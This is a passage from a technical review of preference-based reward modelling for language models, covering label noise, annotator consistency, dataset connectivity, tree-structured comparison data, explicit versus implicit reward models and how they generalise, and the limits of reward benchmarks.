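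The two results are compatible if noise makes the decline start earlier. A model trained on cleaner labels makes fewer mistakes, so a stronger search is needed to find them. AlpacaFarm's human evaluation supports the claim that cleaner labels reduce mistakes. People preferred the responses of the PPO model trained on GPT-4's more consistent labels to those of a reference model 50 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for the PPO model trained on the noisy simulated labels and 44 percent for the model before PPO. Training on the noisy labels therefore brought no measurable benefit for human readers. The GPT-4 prompt may also have reflected human preferences better on average, so consistency may not explain the whole difference.

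### Noise changes which training method works best

Random flips, as in AlpacaFarm and Coste and colleagues' study, are equally likely for close pairs and clear ones. Sun and colleagues instead used Bradley–Terry noise, which mostly affects close pairs. Raising β from 0.5 to 10 lowered the error rate from 38 to 5 percent in datasets of 40,000 comparisons. They used six language models and two datasets of conversations, one about helpfulness and the other about harmlessness. Their reward models were small networks or decision trees that took in a numerical summary of each response. They judged each reward model by the gold reward of the response it scored highest out of 500.

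They compared the usual Bradley–Terry loss with a simpler method, which splits each comparison into two examples. A classifier learns to predict whether a response won, without seeing its opponent, and its output serves as the reward. The Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong, and the classifiers did better at higher error rates.

The study has no condition with exact labels, but we can work out the classifier's ideal output in that case. If opponents are random responses to the same prompt, a response that is better than 90 percent of them wins 90 percent of the time, so the ideal output is the response's percentile. This stays finite, while the Bradley–Terry scores grow without limit. Percentiles preserve the ranking within a prompt, so they are enough for best-of-n sampling. But in a finite dataset where each response appears once, a flexible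 classifier can also fit every label and become overconfident.

Sun and colleagues also let the gold model compare responses to different prompts. With β = 1 and 40,000 comparisons, this gave better reward models than comparing two responses to the same prompt. The improvement was largest when the same-prompt responses were similar in quality. To test this, they generated ten responses per prompt and compared either the middle two in the ranking or the best and worst. Reward models trained on the middle pairs often brought no improvement. Comparisons across prompts helped considerably in that case, but made little difference when the pairs were the best and worst responses. Randomly chosen pairs had about the same average quality gap as the middle pairs, so ordinary datasets may have the same weakness.

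Comparisons across prompts could help in two ways. They have larger reward gaps, so a judge with β = 1 makes fewer mistakes, and they pair responses that would otherwise never be compared, which may improve connectivity. With an exact judge, only the second benefit would remain, because an exact judge also labels close pairs correctly. The main experiment uses noisy labels, so it can't separate the two. A gold model can also score any response on one scale, whereas a person may find it hard to say whether a recipe answers one question better than a poem answers another.

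Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses with fairly similar rewards, because their theoretical bound on the error in a reward gap grows as the win probability approaches 0 or 1. However, larger gaps worked better in the experiments, because best-of-n sampling needs only the right order, which is easier to learn from clear comparisons.

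## Reward models trained on real preference data: how they judge new responses

In simulations, noise, small reward gaps and missing comparisons can each cause errors in a reward model. Real preference data have all three problems, and nobody knows the true reward. Researchers therefore usually report a model's accuracy, which is the share of new pairs where it gives the higher score to the response that a person or another model preferred.

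### How consistent real judges are

Asking people the same question twice measures their own inconsistency separately from their disagreement with others. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this in a study of how a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user. Ten participants judged pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68 percent of 75 comparisons.

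Suppose a judge gives their usual answer to every pair with the same probability p, independently each time. Two answers to the same pair then match with probability p² + (1 − p)², so a match rate of 68 percent means p = 0.8, and one label in five would differ from the judge's usual answer. This is a rough estimate, because some pairs are harder than others and participants could also switch to "about the same".

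Agreement was 74 percent (34 of 46 comparisons) when the first answer had been "much better" and 59 percent (17 of 29) when it had been "slightly better". The Bradley–Terry model predicts such a difference if people state stronger preferences when the gap between responses is larger, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance. The study tested its models only on the "much better" pairs, which excludes the closer comparisons.

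Agreement between different people varies with the task. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80 percent of 300 samples, while language model annotators agreed on more than 90 percent. Models with similar training can share the same mistakes, so their higher agreement doesn't show that their labels match the true reward more closely. If they do share mistakes, their labels would look like those of the consistently wrong judge described at the start, with a high β and a low λ.

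For open-ended requests, there may be no majority preference to recover. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 annotations for each of 500 pairs of responses to such requests. On some pairs, the annotators split almost evenly across all the answer options. If they have different tastes, collecting more labels would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't make either response better.

Published agreement figures can also depend on which labels the researchers kept. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 for 40,476 comparisons, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But three to five people labelled each pair, and the researchers kept only the three labels that agreed most, then dropped pairs where even those three differed by more than two points on the preference scale.

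Keeping only the three most similar of five labels can greatly inflate agreement. If five annotators chose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three would always agree, so the labels kept would agree perfectly. The real annotators used a six-point scale and had to meet quality standards, so their labels surely contain much more information than coin tosses. But the kappa measures agreement only among the labels left after filtering, so an individual annotator's reliability could be much lower.

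The same dataset gives a reason to distrust stated preference strengths. Annotators from one company mostly chose "better", while those from another, who labelled the multilingual part, gave more answers close to a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality. In the first case, a learner that treated "better" as a fixed reward gap would pick up the effects of that training as well as the annotators' preferences.

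### Few labels and few responses per prompt

Recent datasets differ in how many comparisons they contain for each prompt and in how many people judged each one.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Comparisons per prompt | Labels per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | 1 | 3 to 5, of which 3 kept |
| MultiPref | 10,461 | about 2 | 4 |
| Pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* | 500 | 10 | 25 |

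*ResponseRank* (2025) counts 5,323 prompts in MultiPref, the corpus of crowdworker and expert labels mentioned earlier, and trains on one randomly chosen label per pair to imitate how developers typically collect data. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed the share of people who preferred each response, but one of its four source datasets had a single labeller for most comparisons, so it could use only the small part of that dataset with at least two labels. Datasets with several labels per pair, like the three in the table, are therefore a poor guide to how often developers label a pair only once.

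With so few comparisons per prompt, even exact labels would provide little information about the best response to any single prompt. To score a response that wasn't in its training data, a reward model has to rely on features which that response shares with responses to other prompts.

### Four training sets and one test set

Pukdee and colleagues tested how well this works with real data. For each of four datasets, they trained a linear reward model on 10,000 pairs, using fixed internal representations of the responses from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All four reward models ranked the same test pairs from UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions and responses. The table gives averages over five random seeds.

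| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF have fairly large margins but low connectivity to the test pairs. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of models trained on these datasets to a mismatch in subject matter, since both emphasise safety. SHP, which comes from online forums, has the highest connectivity, but UltraFeedback has a larger margin and yields the highest accuracy. The researchers conclude that good generalisation needs both a large margin and high connectivity.

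Four datasets are too few to establish this. Ranking them by connectivity gives a different order from ranking them by accuracy, and a random order would match the accuracy ranking at least as well about one time in five. Ranking by margin matches accuracy less well. HH-RLHF also has a larger margin and higher connectivity than PKU-SafeRLHF, but its accuracy is no higher, although the difference in accuracy is within the variation between seeds. The top result also fits a simpler explanation, that a model does best on the kind of data it was trained on.

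The theorem about accuracy uses gaps in the true reward, but the margins in the table come from the trained models. The analysis of training showed that learned gaps can keep growing if the model can fit every label. This linear model may come close to doing that, since it has 4,096 weights for 10,000 pairs. Its margins could then reflect how long training lasted as well as how far apart the responses are.

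UltraFeedback's connectivity for its own test set is also surprisingly low, at about 0.0009, when it should be 1 if the training and test pairs come from the same distribution. The measure depends on the worst-covered combination of features, and a small sample can make the worst of thousands of combinations look much worse than it is. Pukdee and colleagues don't explain the gap, so the values may be useful for comparing datasets but not as absolute measures. They note that a more flexible model can only have lower connectivity, so a low value for a linear model is a warning for larger ones.

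The test labels came from a reward model in the family described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). They follow that model's scores exactly, so they are consistent with one another, but inconsistency remains in the training labels. "Accuracy" here means agreement with another reward model, whose scores may not match what people prefer.

### Which comparisons to collect

More data alone may not improve a reward model. In an experiment reported in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small initial set brought almost no improvement, while adding curated pairs improved the model steadily. Curation affects both the quality of the labels and the choice of pairs, so this result doesn't show whether the uncurated pairs failed to help because of their labels or because of how they were chosen.

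A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between labelling new pairs and relabelling old ones. If each label is correct with probability 0.8, a developer with 30,000 labels could label 30,000 pairs once and get 20 percent wrong, or label 10,000 pairs three times, take the majority, and get about 10 percent wrong. Under the Bradley–Terry model with shared features, a label on a new pair carries about as much information as a repeated one and can also cover a new combination of features. With an exact judge, a repeated label adds no information.

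*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that, when the labeling budget is limited, it is more useful to label pairs that the current reward model scores similarly, and that developers should use more of the budget in early rounds of training. This seems to conflict with the simulations of Sun and colleagues, where pairs with large gaps in the true reward were more useful. But similar scores can mean that the model has not yet learned to tell the two responses apart, even if the true gap is large.

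The results also depend on the judge. The labels in this experiment came from an exact synthetic judge, which is as reliable on close pairs as on clear ones. People are probably less reliable on close pairs and may take longer to judge them. The experiment treated every label as taking the same amount of time, whereas the annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* took from 10 seconds to 5 minutes per pair.

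Developers can also change how the responses in a pair relate to each other. *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of producing them. In the usual "chain" arrangement, a language model writes every response independently. In the "tree" arrangement, it writes a beginning, continues it in two ways, and then branches again. Three levels of branching give up to eight complete responses, many of which share their first sentences. A comparison between two of these responses mostly concerns the part where they differ.

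Qiu and colleagues built datasets of about 20,000 pairs of each kind for conversation, dialogue summaries and school mathematics, and had GPT-4 label the pairs. They trained a reward model on each dataset, used it to train a policy with PPO, and had GPT-4 compare the results.

| Task | Tree beats chain | Tree beats starting model | Chain beats starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 74% | 78% | 72% |
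| Mathematics | 63% | 65% | 57% |
| Dialogue summaries | 58% | 66% | 58% |

Because GPT-4 was both the labeller and the judge, a policy could win by learning GPT-4's biases. The mathematics results can be checked independently against the correct answers. The starting model solved 36 percent of the test problems, the policy trained with the chain reward model solved 43 percent, and the one trained with the tree reward model solved 51 percent. The benefit in mathematics therefore doesn't come only from matching GPT-4's biases. The tree datasets also required less reading, because their responses were on average about 21 percent shorter than those in the chain datasets, excluding the shared beginnings.

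The two arrangements also differed in sampling temperature, which controls how varied a model's text is. The chain responses all used the same temperature. For the trees, Qiu and colleagues started with a higher temperature, lowered it at deeper levels and raised it when two branches looked too similar. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more varied responses. They designed both arrangements to have similar numbers of responses per prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether more responses would help.

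One theory of how reward models judge new responses treats responses as points in a network. Some links are comparisons, and others join responses that the pretrained model already treats as related. If one link suggests that A is 10 points better than B and another that B is 5 points better than C, then A should be about 15 points better than C. Each link adds uncertainty, so the estimate is most reliable when few links separate the two responses.

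The theory gives trees an advantage only for very diverse tasks with limited data. Even then, it compares only upper bounds on the uncertainty. The ratio of these bounds is (ln n)^(1−α)/ln ln n for n comparisons, where α, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly the responses separate into groups of similar ones as the groups get smaller. For 20,000 comparisons, the ratio is about 1.4 at α = 0.5, which favours trees, but about 0.7 at α = 0.8, which doesn't. The formula leaves out constant factors, so it can't predict which arrangement should do better with this many comparisons.

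If the judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula with one true reward, the formula holds however the developer chose the pairs, even if the responses come from a tree and share a beginning. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may not fit if the winner and loser depend on each other, for example because someone wrote the winner by editing the loser. This is a possible argument against trees, since responses with a shared beginning clearly depend on each other, but independence is only a sufficient condition for the model to fit.

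### New wording and new subjects

A reward model can fail on a new response even when the response's meaning is familiar. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared explicit reward models, which have an extra output for the score, with the implicit reward models that DPO derives from the policy's probabilities. Both kinds started from the same language models and trained on the same pairs with the same loss.

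In a small experiment, the researchers wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained explicit and implicit reward models to rank agreement higher. Both kinds of model then ranked these responses perfectly, even for new statements. When the responses were reworded with the same meaning, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2 percent of the time. The implicit models had learned to rank one set of words higher, and they ranked the paraphrases in the opposite order.

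The explanation comes from how one training step changes the score of a response that isn't in the data. If the internal representations stay fixed, an explicit model's score for the new response changes in proportion to

h(new) · (h(winner) − h(loser)),

where h is the representation. Suppose the winner is at (1,0), the loser at (0,1) and a paraphrase of the winner at (0.9, 0.1). The product is 0.8, so the paraphrase's score rises too. This works because pretraining has placed responses with similar meanings close together.

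Training an implicit model changes the probabilities of particular words. Suppose every response is a single word, and "yes" beats "no". Training raises the model's raw output for "yes" and lowers it for "no", but doesn't change its output for any other word. The training data therefore don't affect how the model ranks "certainly" against "never", just as action D kept its starting score in the running example. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model's accuracy on such unseen words stays at 50 percent throughout training. With the same data, an explicit model approaches the maximum-margin solution and correctly ranks every pair that this solution ranks correctly.

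On longer responses, the implicit reward model can do worse than chance. Raising the probability of one word in a given context can lower the probability of other likely words, including the words a paraphrase would use.

The effect also appears in realistic data, though it is smaller. Razin and colleagues trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on either UltraFeedback or RewardMATH, which contains correct and incorrect solutions to math problems. They used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase the UltraFeedback test responses or translate them into French or Spanish.

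| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH problems | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Another mathematics test | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

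Even the explicit model scores almost nine percentage points lower on UltraFeedback when the responses are reworded. Its representations therefore depend more on wording than the small experiment suggests, though the rewriting may also have changed the quality of some responses.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that implicit models consistently do worse than explicit ones. In the third row of the table, however, the implicit models are ahead by ten points on new subjects. Razin and colleagues do not settle why. Their explanation accounts for sensitivity to wording, but it doesn't predict which kind of model will do better on a new subject.

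### Benchmark accuracy and the trained policy

Public benchmarks measure how well reward models rank pairs they did not train on. By 2025, the best models scored above 95 percent on RewardBench, which had been the usual test. Wang and colleagues argue that RewardBench no longer separates strong models and that some of its pairs contain clues unrelated to quality. In its mathematics pairs, for example, the better response puts the final answer in a box and the worse one puts it after the heading "# Answer", so a model could rank these pairs correctly without checking the mathematics.

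RM-Bench covers similar subjects but is harder. Wang and colleagues report earlier best scores of 70.1 percent overall and 56.1 percent on the hardest part, where guessing would give 50 percent. Their own best model, built by training a 70-billion-parameter language model on HelpSteer3-Preference, scored 82.4 percent overall. Another of their models scored 73.7 percent on JudgeBench, which tests models that evaluate other models' answers.

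They also report that generative reward models, which write their judgment as text, improve further when trained on the same data. This bears on the choice between reward models and preference models because a text-writing model can in principle read two responses together. But writing out a judgment also lets the model reason before deciding, so the improvement doesn't show whether giving up a single score helps. Razin and colleagues tested a different generative model that judges one response at a time and uses the probability of the word "Yes" as its score. It behaved much like their other explicit models.

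A more accurate reward model does not necessarily produce a better policy. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but most training methods also use their size. In the earlier example with τ = 1, shrinking the scores of A, B and C from 2, 1 and 0 to 0.02, 0.01 and 0 keeps every pair in the right order but lowers the policy's probability of choosing A from 67 to 34 percent. In earlier work, Razin and colleagues proved that small differences between scores also slow reinforcement learning. In their comparison of explicit and implicit reward models, the explicit ones had larger gaps between scores, relative to the scores' overall spread.

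Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the responses and selects the one ranked first. Suppose a reward model ranks 500 responses perfectly except that it puts the worst one first. It gets 499 of the 124,750 pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 99.6 percent, yet best-of-500 sampling selects the worst response. A test with two random responses per prompt would include that response only 0.4 percent of the time.

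*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) supports this concern with a simulation in which a judge with β = 0.5 labels the test pairs. The simulation kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied the number of responses per prompt. With more responses per prompt, accuracy better predicted the policy's shortfall under best-of-n sampling, although each additional response soon helped little. More responses had no clear advantage for policies trained with PPO. The simulation varied only the test set, so it can't show whether more responses per prompt would improve the training data.

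### Tasks with checkable answers

The closest real equivalent to an exact judge is a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Its verdicts are always consistent, and errors are rare if the problem has one clear solution. But its reward has only two values, so a correct solution beats an incorrect one and any two correct solutions tie, even if one is far easier to follow. Comparisons from this program therefore can't identify the best correct solution, however many are collected.

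Razin and colleagues' clearest example uses Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. A program can check such a route quickly, but finding one can be very hard. They trained explicit and implicit reward models, both based on a language model with 1 billion parameters, on pairs of correct and incorrect routes. On new networks, the explicit models identified the correct route in 98.0 percent of pairs and the implicit models in 99.3 percent.

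The implicit models never produced a correct route themselves, which counts against the idea that they do worse elsewhere because they have to learn to generate good responses as well as recognise them. An implicit model can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one without raising the total probability of correct responses by more than a factor of e^(δ/τ). With δ = τ, that probability could rise from one in a billion to less than three in a billion.

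Results on mathematical problems are similar as long as the test resembles the training data. Both kinds of reward model ranked about 97 percent of held-out RewardMATH pairs correctly, compared with 65 to 75 percent for models trained and tested on UltraFeedback. Reliable labels may explain part of this difference, but telling a correct solution from an incorrect one may also be easier than choosing between two reasonable replies in a conversation. Inconsistent test labels would limit even a perfect model's score on UltraFeedback.

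The explicit models scored 98.8 percent on the other mathematics test, the mathematics part of RewardBench. This result is harder to interpret because the format of an answer can reveal which response is better. The models may have recognised correct reasoning or learned to prefer a certain format. The implicit models scored 51.5 percent on the same pairs, so correct labels and near-perfect accuracy on held-out problems didn't guarantee success even within mathematics.

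Outside mathematics, both kinds of model were close to guessing, with 50.5 and 51.7 percent on general chat and code. Correct labels can't prevent this, because a reward function that ranks mathematical solutions correctly can rank conversational replies in any order and still agree with every comparison in the training data.
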